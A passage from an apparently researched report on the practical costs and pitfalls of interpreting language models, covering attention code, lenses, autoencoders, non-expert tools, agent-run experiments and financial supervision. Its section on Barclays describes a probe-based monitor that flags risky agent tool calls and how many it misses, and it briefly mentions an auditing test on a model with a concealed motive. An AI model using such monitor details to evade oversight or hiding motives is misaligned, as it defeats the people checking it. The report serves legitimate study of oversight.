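| All attention weights | 32 × 32 × 8,192 × 8,192 × 2 bytes | 137 GB |
| Attention weights of the last position | 32 × 32 × 8,192 × 2 bytes | 17 MB |
| All hidden states | 32 × 8,192 × 4,096 × 2 bytes | 2.1 GB |
| A surrogate with 64 ablations | 64 × 8,192 tokens | 524,000 tokens |

The model's eight billion parameters take up another 16 GB. A graphics processor (GPU) with 80 GB of memory can therefore hold the model and all its hidden states, but not all its attention weights. The difference grows with the length of the prompt because attention compares every token with every other. At 131,072 tokens, the hidden states would take up 34 GB and the attention weights about 35,000 GB. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) notes that interpretability research usually uses fairly short prompts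 and calls work on 64,000 to 128,000 tokens an open challenge.

### Running the surrogate

A GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would process the 524,000 tokens in under half a minute. *PULSE* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of about two operations per parameter for each token, which is 16 billion operations per token for this model. The 64 ablations therefore take 8.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, and the comparisons between tokens, which the rule leaves out, add about an eighth. Deleting text instead of masking it shortens the prompts and reduces the total.

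Making sure the model receives the right text is harder. Chat models are trained on text in a template that marks where the user's message begins and ends and where the reply should start. If the investigator leaves out the template, the model may treat the question as part of a document to continue. It still gives every token a probability, so the code can calculate log-odds for "no" and fit a surrogate to them. The investigator should first let the model write its answer and check that it matches the one the user saw.

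The investigator must next choose which tokens count as "no" and "yes". Most vocabularies have separate tokens for "no" and "No", and for each with a space in front. Suppose the model gives the capitalised words, each with a space in front, probabilities of 0.93 for "No" and 0.05 for "Yes", and gives lowercase "no" and "yes" 0.001 and 0.002. The log-odds of "no" are 2.9 with the capitalised pair and −0.7 with the lowercase pair, so an investigator who picked the lowercase tokens would be explaining a "yes" when the model's most likely answer is "No". *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes a library that includes the first token of each answer both with and without the space, but the investigator still has to supply the capitalised forms.

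Token boundaries can also cause errors inside the passage. A full stop and the line break after it may form a single token, so a sentence doesn't always correspond to a whole number of tokens. If the code rounds in the wrong direction, deleting S2 may also remove the start of S3. Printing a few altered prompts as text usually reveals this error.

The investigator also has to decide what replaces the deleted text. Huang and Chan replace the vectors of removed tokens with zeros, and they distinguish two ways of running the model afterwards: recalculating the attention weights for the altered prompt, or keeping the weights from the original run. If the weights are recalculated after S4 is removed, heads that had attended to S4 can shift to S2, and the log-odds may barely fall. If the weights stay fixed, those heads keep attending to the zeroed positions, so the drop may be larger. The first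 drop measures how the model performs without S4, and the second is closer to how much S4 contributed to the original run. A reported "effect of removing S4" is therefore ambiguous unless the report states which method was used.

### Getting the attention weights

The software may not have kept the attention weights needed to draw a heatmap. A GPU has a large, slow memory and a small, fast one on the chip. Ordinary attention code writes the full table of weights to the slow memory and reads it back, and for long prompts, moving these numbers takes most of the time. *FlashAttention* (2022) avoids this by splitting the table into blocks that fit on the chip. It does every step for one block, adds the result to a running total and discards the weights.

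Softmax needs the sum over a whole row before it can calculate any share. The code therefore keeps the largest score so far, a running sum and a running weighted sum of the value vectors, and it rescales both sums when a larger score appears. Suppose one block has scores of 0 and 1 and the next has a score of 2. After the first block, the largest score is 1 and the sum is e⁻¹ + 1 = 1.368. When the 2 arrives, the code multiplies the old sum by e⁻¹ and adds 1, which gives 1.503. It updates the weighted sum in the same way, so the three value vectors have weights of 0.135, 0.368 and 1. Dividing by 1.503 gives shares of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, the same as an ordinary softmax, although the code never stores them as a row.

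*FlashAttention-2* (2023) reports that FlashAttention makes attention two to four times as fast. According to *StreamKL* (2026), the memory it needs grows in proportion to the prompt's length, rather than to the square of the length as in ordinary attention. Nearly everyone who runs a large model therefore uses fast code of this kind. Many researchers load models through Hugging Face's Transformers library, whose documentation, *Attention backends*, lists several fast implementations. To get the attention weights, the investigator has to switch to the basic implementation, called "eager". Otherwise, some releases of the library return an empty entry for each layer.

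Switching to eager mode makes the model slower and brings back the memory problem. It also changes the arithmetic, so a heatmap from eager mode comes from a slightly different calculation than the one that produced the user's answer. Fast attention adds numbers in a different order than ordinary attention, which changes the rounding. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the two outputs as exactly the same, but that is true only of the formula. Some newer code, such as that in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026), also uses an approximate exponential to gain speed.

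The difference can also be a bug. SemanticDiff's *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True* records a repair to the Transformers library. The code for Llama models mishandled the attention mask, which controls the tokens each position can use, but only when someone requested the attention weights. Gemma, OLMo and other models had copies of the same code. Requesting the weights to explain a model could therefore change how the model behaved. The developers also added tests to check that the fast and basic code give matching outputs. An investigator can make the same check by comparing the log-odds of "no" in both modes before drawing the heatmap.

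An investigator who needs the weights for only the last position can keep the fast code, save the queries and keys, and calculate just that position's row in each head. This takes 17 MB instead of 137 GB. Attention rollout needs all the rows, but it averages over heads, so the code can process one layer at a time and keep a single averaged table for each. The 32 tables take 4.3 GB.

### Reading the hidden state

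An investigator can read hidden states without a special mode. They run the prompt once, save the vector at a chosen layer and position, and apply a lens or probe. They can still make a mistake in choosing the layer, the position, or the lens or probe.

With a chat template, the last position is usually a marker that opens the model's reply, not the question mark after "1950". Code that batches prompts of different lengths also adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. If the padding comes at the end, the last position of a short prompt contains no text, and a probe will read it without raising an error.

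The first position causes a different problem because, in many models, its hidden state contains a few enormous numbers that can dominate an average. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* fitted the Jacobian lens three times, first with every position, then without the first 16, and then without the first 32. In early layers, the typical rank of the right word improved from 8,320 to 1,937 and then to 408. The logit lens still did better, but an investigator who fitted the Jacobian lens only with every position would have had a much worse lens without knowing why.

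These outliers also affect sparse autoencoders. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranked features by how much removing them worsened the model's predictions. For Qwen-2.5-7B, only 6% of the top 50 features recurred across ordinary autoencoders. The share rose to 99.5% when the extreme activations bypassed the autoencoder. For Gemma-2-2B, it rose only from 87% to 93.5%. A few abnormal positions may therefore cause some of the disagreement between training runs, and how much depends on the model.

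The final normalisation that a lens uses rescales the hidden state and multiplies each entry by a learned number. Code that leaves out the multiplication can reverse the reading. For example, the rescaled state might be (1, 1), with learned multipliers of (2, 0.5) and a "no" minus "yes" direction of (3, −4). The log-odds are 2 × 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 4, which favours "no". Without the multipliers they are 3 − 4 = −1, which favours "yes".

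A library update can introduce this mistake into code that used to be correct. TransformerLens, a popular library for studying models' internals, used to build the multipliers into a model's last matrix when loading it. Version 3 leaves the matrices unchanged unless the user turns on a compatibility setting. Code that relied on the built-in multipliers may still run but give different results. Applying the logit lens to the final layer is a good check, because the result must match the model's real output.

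Patching hidden states requires extra runs of the model, unlike reading them. Testing each layer and position separately would take 262,144 runs of the 8,192-token prompt, or more than two billion tokens. Patching only the last position, one layer at a time, takes 32 runs, and patching all the positions in a sentence together takes another 32. The investigator therefore has to guess in advance where the information is likely to be. Starting with a patch that copies each hidden state onto itself helps catch bugs, because it shouldn't change the output.

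### Rounding and the served model

Two-byte numbers can be too coarse to measure small effects. A common format, bfloat16, can represent numbers between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. If the logits of "no" and "yes" both lie in that range and the code rounds them to this format, deleting S4 could appear to change the log-odds by anything from 0.125 to 0.5, when the real change is 0.3. S4 might then seem more important than S2. Calculating the last step with four-byte numbers avoids this rounding, though earlier layers still introduce some. One check in *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* compared the lens's gradients with the effects of tiny changes to GPT-2's hidden states. The late hidden states were so large that four-byte rounding erased the changes, and the check worked only with eight-byte numbers.

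The model that answers users may also differ from the investigator's copy. A provider may store the parameters less precisely, add its own instructions before the user's prompt or move to a newer version. Research software has also introduced differences. Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that earlier versions rebuilt every architecture inside the library, and that any divergence from the original was "a latent source of bugs". The new version attaches its tools to the original code instead. When the provider returns log-probabilities, the investigator can compare them with the copy's on the same prompts. If the served model's log-odds for the bridge are 3.0 and the copy's are 1.8, the investigator should find the reason before offering an explanation.

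### A shift that reached one prompt in sixteen

Dumas describes a failure that affected many interpretability experiments. In older versions of the Transformers library, each layer of a Qwen or Llama model returned a list whose first item contained the hidden states. From version 4.54, the layer returned the hidden states directly. Programs written for the old format often kept running without an error message.

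Suppose an investigator repeats the earlier test of a probe's "open" direction on 16 passages. Each is like the bridge passage without S4 and has log-odds of 2.7 for "no". The program adds the direction to `output[0]` at layer 18. In the old version, `output[0]` is the first item of a list and contains the hidden states for all 16 prompts. In the new version, the same expression selects only the first prompt's hidden states. The direction can be added to either, so the program finishes without an error in both versions.

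If the shift lowers the log-odds to 0.4, the old version gives an average drop of 2.3. The new version lowers the log-odds by 2.3 for only the first of the 16 prompts, so the average drop is 0.14. The investigator would conclude that the model hardly uses this direction. Testing the program on a single prompt would not have revealed the problem, because both versions do the same thing with one prompt.

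Looking at the 16 results separately would reveal the mistake at once. When Dumas's library loads a model, it also checks that the outputs have the expected shapes, that interventions change the output, and that attention weights add up to one if the user has requested them. These checks caught the change in the Transformers library on the day it appeared. Dumas describes them as sanity checks, not guarantees, and they can't detect a wrong template or a badly chosen answer token.

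### Shared heads and experts

Code also has to allow for differences between architectures. In many recent models, several attention heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 heads that calculate queries but only eight sets of keys and values. The attention weights still take 137 GB, because each of the 32 heads calculates its own. An investigator who patches one set of values changes four heads at once, and may attribute the combined effect to a single head. TransformerLens' *Releases* lists an option that separates the shared sets so users can study each head individually.

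A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Tencent's Hy3-preview has 192 experts in each mixture layer, plus one that is always active, according to Hugging Face's *Hy3-preview* (2026). Each routed expert either runs or doesn't, so if the two candidates for the last place have scores of 0.501 and 0.499, an error of 0.003 can change which one runs.

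Small rounding errors can therefore grow. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a test on Mixtral, an older mixture-of-experts model, in which the logits' errors relative to the original code had a standard deviation of about 0.002. This is far smaller than an effect of 0.3, but the errors can be larger on prompts where the router changes its choice. The page recommends leaving the weights unprocessed or using a more precise number format.

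Routing also makes an ablation harder to interpret. Deleting S4 may send the question's tokens to different experts, and the change in the log-odds then combines the loss of S4's information with the effect of running different MLPs. Recording which experts ran before and after the deletion helps separate the two. Keeping the original experts, like keeping the original attention weights, measures a different effect from deletion alone.

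### The cost of training a stand-in

Lenses and probes are small, but a sparse autoencoder can be larger than the part of the model it describes. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, an autoencoder with 65,536 features has about 537 million parameters. Autoencoders for all 32 layers would have a total of 17 billion parameters, about twice as many as the model. In a cross-layer transcoder, every feature can write to all later layers, so the same number of features per layer would require about 150 billion parameters. Saving one layer's hidden states for a billion tokens of training data takes 8 terabytes.

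Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports the resources used to train a full set for the five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. For the first Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind (2024) reported storing about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 petabytes) of data and using 15% of the computing power used to train Gemma 2 9B.

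In a multi-layer surrogate, the number of parameters and the computation needed by a simple implementation both grow with the square of the number of layers. To reduce the computation, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, used code that skips inactive features, split the parameters across many processors, and started the multi-layer versions from single-layer ones they had already trained. Even so, they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. They also note that researchers don't agree on a reliable measure of an autoencoder's quality, so an investigator has no clear sign of when to stop adding computation.

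A university group can carry out smaller projects. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), training one autoencoder on 1.5 billion tokens took about 12 hours on a single H100 data-centre GPU. *CLT-Forge* (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for a one-billion-parameter model in 17.5 hours on eight H100s, and the transcoder explained about 75% of the variance. A full study takes more computing than a single training run, however. The experiments reported in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) took 1,000 to 1,200 hours on the newer H200, not counting exploratory runs.

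Most investigators download a finished autoencoder and then have to check that it fits their model. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides autoencoders for every layer of seven Qwen models. Six are base models, which haven't had the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. An autoencoder trained on a base model may work on the chat version, but the investigator has to measure the reconstruction error on chat prompts first. McDougall and colleagues avoided the mismatch by training their autoencoders further on conversations with the chat models.

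### What the libraries automate

Software now does much of the routine work. Captum, a general attribution library, makes the deletions or computes the gradients for methods such as LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients. Inseq specialises in generated text and scores how much each earlier token contributed to each new one. TransformerLens and nnsight let users save or replace attention outputs and hidden states. Larson says TransformerLens 3.0 supports 48 architectures and 9,000 models, although at its release in April 2026 it couldn't yet split a model across several GPUs.

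The team behind nnsight also runs a service that lets researchers study large models on remote machines, and *eDIF* (2025) describes a European counterpart. Neuronpedia reports that the circuit-tracer library, which produces attribution graphs, now accepts any model in the Transformers library once the user writes a short list that matches the names of its parts. The user still needs transcoders trained on that model.

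*KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes existing tools as "fragmented and code-intensive" and puts a chat interface on top of them. A user can ask how a model attends from the word "she", and a language model picks the tool, runs it and explains the result. If the user hasn't supplied a sentence, the system writes one. This makes it easier to get started, but the resulting heatmap then shows attention in the system's sentence rather than one from the user.

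These libraries remove a good deal of programming, and their built-in tests catch some errors. The investigator still has to choose a comparison that would show if the explanation is wrong, such as a passage that omits S4 and has later repair dates. The checks in the last column of the table below include comparisons with control tasks and random networks, which weaker explanations fail.

| Method | Access | Computing cost for the 8,192-token prompt | Skills | Checks before the result counts as evidence |
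|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local surrogate | Log-probabilities, or many repeated answers | 64 runs, up to 524,000 tokens | Prompt formatting, sampling, regression | Predict new deletions, including several sentences at once |
| Proxy model | Weights or log-probabilities of the proxy, and answers from the target | Mostly runs of the cheaper model | As for a surrogate, plus choosing the proxy | Same answer from both models; repeat key deletions on the target |
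| Attention map | Weights | One run; 17 MB for the last position, 137 GB for everything | Attention code, combining heads and layers | Same log-odds in fast and basic modes; block attention to the highlighted text |
| Gradients and relevance scores | Weights | One forward and one backward pass | Calculus, numerical precision | Compare with deletions; repeat on a randomised network |
| Probe or lens | Weights, and labelled examples for a probe | One run to read; hundreds or thousands of prompts to fit | Linear algebra, statistics | Control labels or unrelated prompts; change the state and measure the answer |
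| Activation patching | Weights, with the ability to change hidden states | Two runs to record, then one for each patch | Matched prompts, experimental design | Copying a state onto itself changes nothing; compare with random directions |
| Sparse autoencoder or transcoder | Weights, and a trained stand-in | One run if a stand-in exists; otherwise from about 12 GPU-hours to a laboratory-scale project | Large-scale training, data handling | Low error on the prompt; same feature in a second training run; change it in the original model |

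## Who can produce and judge these explanations

Few people who rely on language models have the training to run controls such as comparing a probe with random networks, so one view is that explaining a model is specialist work. One reason, given by Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) in *PatchLens*, is that each method supports only a limited conclusion, and while experts allow for this out of habit, the output contains no warning for anyone else. The opposing view is that the main obstacle is software. Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-FACETS* that most tools for auditing language models require programming, which excludes the compliance officers and subject experts who are responsible for the audit. If they are right, better interfaces and AI agents could open the work to many more people.

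Both views can be partly right, because running a method and judging its result are different skills. Someone can patch a hidden state by dragging a box across a screen without knowing what a change in the model's answer proves.

Professionals also misjudge results. According to Lincroft and colleagues, a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists trusted the output of standard explanation tools too much and applied it beyond what the methods support. That study predates today's language models. Lincroft and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Hendrik Schuff and colleagues, in which ordinary readers thought highlighted text had caused a prediction when the model hadn't relied on it. Most research of this kind concerns scores for parts of the input, often in other types of model, so it is only indirect evidence of how people interpret lens or patching results.

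### Patching by drag and drop

PatchLens is a browser interface for the logit lens and activation patching. It displays a prompt as a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Each cell contains the word the lens ranks first. The user patches a hidden state by dragging a cell from one prompt's grid onto another's.

In the main example, one prompt asks for the city of the Eiffel Tower and the other for the city of the Colosseum. Dragging the layer-20 cell at "Tower" onto the Colosseum prompt changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The lens ranks "France" first in that cell and "Paris" third, so a user could easily conclude that moving "France" had changed the answer. Lincroft and colleagues write that the patch shows the answer depended on the words in the cell. It can't show this, because it copies the whole hidden state, including anything the lens doesn't show. Swapping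 only the directions for those words, as the Jacobian-lens study did, would be a better test.

In an evaluation of the PatchLens interface, people with no formal background in AI took part in a one-hour session. They were randomly assigned to use either PatchLens with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model or Transformer Explainer, an interactive website that teaches the parts of a transformer using the much smaller GPT-2. After exclusions, there were 32 people in the PatchLens group and 29 in the Transformer Explainer group.

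Both groups then answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text. The PatchLens group got 7.44 right on average and the other group 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more. The study therefore doesn't establish which tool is better for learning, but it makes a large advantage for PatchLens unlikely.

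However, 21 of the 32 people using PatchLens wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 using Transformer Explainer. PatchLens users also found the session slightly less demanding, with a median rating of 7 out of 10 against 8. They more often had trouble operating the interface, while Transformer Explainer users more often had trouble with the jargon.

The 13 questions covered matters such as whether a chatbot looks up its answers or predicts them, and none asked participants to interpret a lens reading or a patch. The study therefore shows that non-experts can run these methods within an hour, but it didn't measure whether their conclusions were correct. PatchLens users showed a slight sign of overconfidence. They answered 57% of the questions correctly, compared with 67% for the other group, but rated their own understanding about as highly (3.45 against 3.30 out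 of 5). With so few participants, this could easily be due to chance.

The tutorial also made interpretation easier than it is in practice, because the researchers had already checked that its prompts gave readable results. When a patch changes nothing, the information may be elsewhere in the network, the two prompts may be badly matched, or the tool may have failed. Lincroft and colleagues point out that a beginner can't tell which of these has happened.

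An earlier workshop, in which thirteen philosophy graduate students used the logit lens through a programming notebook, gives a better idea of where beginners get stuck. One student was looking for gender stereotypes and gave the model the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly before the final layer predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student was unsure how to get from this observation to "firm conclusions about general trends in model behavior", which would require many more prompts, including some with no connection to gender. When asked what they thought of such techniques, several students had no view or said their trust in the lens came from the instructors.

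Knowing more about how a model works may not make people better at judging its answers. Lincroft and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru, in which a short lesson on a model's mechanism and limitations didn't stop people from following its wrong recommendations but did make them ignore more of its correct ones.

### Leaving the experiment to an AI

KnowThyself, the chat interface by Prasai and colleagues, also chooses the method for the user by comparing the question with descriptions of its four tools and picking the closest match. Two tools display attention weights and activations, one searches the research literature, and one tests a model for bias and toxic language. As Prasai and colleagues describe them, none deletes text or changes a hidden state.

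A user who asked why the model answered "no" about the bridge might therefore get an attention heatmap with an explanation written by Gemma 3 27B. If the heatmap highlighted 1948 and 1952, the explanation might be that the model had compared the dates, although the heatmap can't establish that. Prasai and colleagues demonstrate the system on two example questions but report no user study and no test of whether its explanations are correct.

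An AI agent can run experiments and draft an article about them, which is far more than choosing among four tools. *J-space, open models*, published by Elie in July 2026, reports six experiments that extended the Jacobian-lens study to open models. Elie, who claims no expertise in the field, discussed ideas with Claude Fable and then let it run the experiments almost autonomously on a computing cluster. The agent also drafted the article. Elie says there would have been no time for the experiments without the agent, and warns that the designs may not make sense to an expert.

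One experiment measured how long a small change to a hidden state keeps affecting later output. When Elie and the agent ran it on passages of 4,096 tokens, changes in the middle layers of a Qwen model had 26% as much effect 96 tokens later as they had 12 tokens later, and the effect kept fading with distance. An earlier measurement on passages of 128 tokens had given 56%, which seemed to fit the idea that those layers retain information. But in a passage that short, only about the first thirty positions have any text 96 tokens after them, and early positions may behave differently from the rest. In both measurements, changes in early layers faded most slowly and changes in the last layers fastest.

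This supports both views. A non-expert and an agent produced a result, found a flaw in it and corrected it, as specialists are supposed to do. But the first result looked convincing because it agreed with a published theory, and the code had worked as intended. According to Elie's article, every number was recalculated from the saved results. That check catches copying errors, but the misleading 56% would have passed it. Somebody had to think of the short passages as a possible cause.

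### How often agents get it right

*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tested ten configurations of AI agents on 20 tasks involving sparse autoencoder features. The agents came close to an expert baseline at finding features that distinguish one concept from another, which show that information is present in the model. They did much worse at finding features they could use to change the model's behaviour (causal steering). Success depended on testing hypotheses rigorously, designing informative counterexamples and reading the results correctly, not on running more experiments. The philosophy students lacked these same skills.

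The accuracy of an agent's explanations is hard to measure because there is seldom an agreed answer, so researchers often compare them with explanations by human experts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) tried this with an agent that designed its own experiments to explain individual components of a model. The agent seemed to do about as well as earlier human analyses, but a closer look showed that agreement with those analyses was a poor test. The human explanations could be incomplete or subjective, and the agent's were sometimes more accurate, so an agent would have lost points for correcting an expert's mistake.

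This also weakens the case for leaving the work to specialists, since their explanations need checking too. Ameisen and colleagues, for instance, at first misread a feature in their own study of addition.

Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the answer themselves. In Anthropic's test with a concealed motive, the researchers knew the answer, so the AI auditor's 12% to 15% is a real success rate, though it is weak evidence about easier tasks. For the bridge question, researchers could similarly give an agent two models, one trained to compare dates and one trained to react to "closed", and count how often the agent identified them correctly.

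### Banks and their supervisors

Banks and insurers have to judge explanations as part of their normal work, because supervisors expect them to understand the models behind important decisions. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, reviewed this problem for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements. They list five limitations of current techniques:

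- An explanation may not reflect the model's actual decision.
- A small change to the input can produce a very different explanation.
- An explanation may not hold for a wider population.
- No accepted measure can show that an explanation is correct or complete.
- A misleading explanation can look plausible.

A model can also be harder for a firm to understand when another company supplies it. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because the models came from other companies. National guidelines differ on what a firm should do in this situation. Under US guidance, a bank can rely more on comparisons with other models and on tests of how the output responds to changes in the input. Japanese guidance allows validation based on the best information available. In the United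 Arab Emirates, a firm that doesn't fully understand a bought-in model must treat it as unfit for purpose. Taken literally, the UAE rule would exclude every large language model, since even the companies that train them can't fully explain the models' answers.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing some complex models that fall slightly short of the standard for explanations, if they perform much better than simpler ones and the firm adds safeguards. These safeguards could include repeated stability tests, human oversight and a way to shut the model down quickly. Approval would then depend less on explanations that nobody can verify. But supervisors would still have to decide how far short a model fell, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that training staff to understand firms' submissions is "no trivial task".

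Their own paper illustrates the difficulty by misdescribing LIME in a footnote. LIME gives a risk factor a high score when changing it makes a large difference to the output. It uses similarity to the original input only to decide how much each altered input counts. The footnote says instead that LIME gives higher weights to the risk factors whose outputs most resemble the original input. A supervisor who followed it literally could read a ranking of risk factors backwards.

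cdbf.ch's *Explainability of an AI system*, a Swiss legal commentary on the paper, gives banks similar advice. It recommends training compliance, risk and IT teams in the limits of these techniques as well as in the expectations of FINMA, the Swiss supervisor. It also recommends an independent review that includes tests with LIME and Shapley values.

### Internal monitoring at Barclays

Some bank researchers want to use methods that look inside the model. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025), both at Barclays, argued that mechanistic interpretability could help banks meet regulators' demands, but noted that it was "not yet widely adopted". In October 2026, *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) described a "research setup" that flags an agent about to do something risky. A few days later, in *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*,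 Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) interviewed the two researchers about their monitoring method.

The method is probably the one that Tatsat and Shater (2026) published in May under the same main title, *Beyond the Black Box*. It monitors agents that can call outside tools, for example to look up a balance sheet or send a message. Before each step, sparse autoencoders convert the model's hidden states into features. One probe then predicts from these features whether the step requires a tool, and another predicts whether the next tool call is low, medium or high risk.

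On test data, the first probe was right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B. The risk probe was right 90.3% and 88.5% of the time, only slightly more than the 88.8% and 86.7% that a monitor would have scored by always answering "low", because most of the calls were low-risk. The number of high-risk calls caught is a more useful measure than overall accuracy. The probe for GPT-OSS caught 49 of the 69 high-risk calls and labelled 17 of the 69 low-risk. Tatsat and Shater also report scores that give each risk level equal weight, which are lower, at 0.64 and 0.62 out of 1.

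Ordinary probes on the hidden states were more accurate on this data, but Tatsat and Shater kept the autoencoder because it gives an auditor a list of named features instead of a single score. This helps only if the auditor can judge the list, which their experiments didn't test. For GPT-OSS, the features that best predicted the need for a tool had labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language". An auditor could accept these as typical of financial work or reject them as irrelevant, and couldn't tell from the labels alone which judgment was right.

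The risk features for Gemma are easier to understand, since all five listed concern passwords or logging in. However, Tatsat and Shater had defined authentication as a high-risk action, so the probe may just have learned to recognise that category. When they removed important features, the GPT-OSS probe's predictions changed. They say this tests what the monitor relies on, and that showing whether the features control the model's choice of tool would require changing them while the model writes.

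Both models have public weights. A bank that uses a closed model couldn't monitor it this way unless the provider ran the probes.

### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

European law sets duties towards several groups of people, who need different things from an explanation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote it, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. That wording restricts such decisions but doesn't itself require anyone to explain them.

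The EU AI Act deals more directly with understanding. According to Lucas and colleagues, Article 13 requires that a high-risk system's intended users can interpret its output, and Article 14 requires oversight by people who can understand what the system can and can't do. In a bank, those people would usually be employees. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compare the Act to Singapore's principles for financial firms, which call for giving customers ways to ask about an AI-driven decision, appeal against it and request a review.

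Lucas and colleagues argue that an output can be transparent only to a particular audience, and they designed LLM-FACETS for three: technical experts, subject experts and compliance officers. It runs in a browser and needs no programming. One of its scores is called Faithfulness, but in this tool the word means that the documents supplied to the model support each claim in its response. The bridge answer would score well because S2 and S4 both support "no", and it would score equally well if the model had ignored the passage and guessed. A compliance officer would therefore be wrong to treat the score as evidence of how the model reached its answer.

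An explanation can be faithful in the technical sense and still not help the person affected by the decision. Suppose a toll collector's widow claims a pension for 1950, and an automated system refuses the claim based on the model's answer that the bridge wasn't open. The bank or agency could tell her that S2 has a Shapley value of 2.05 and S4 one of 1.95. Both numbers are correct, but she can't learn from them what she would have to show to change the decision. If she got the repair dates struck from the record, the log-odds of "no" would fall only to 2.6, and the system would still refuse the claim.

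Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that a counterfactual may suit the public better, such as telling an applicant that the bank would have approved a mortgage if the average debt had been 15% lower. The widow would be told that the answer would have been "yes" if the repair dates and the newspaper report had both been left out, so she would know which two records to challenge.

She still wouldn't know whether the system had compared the dates or only reacted to the word "closed". If it had only reacted to the word, she would have grounds to object to the process even though both records were accurate. To find out, someone would have to change the dates and run the model again, or examine its hidden states, and then tell her the result in words she could use in an appeal.
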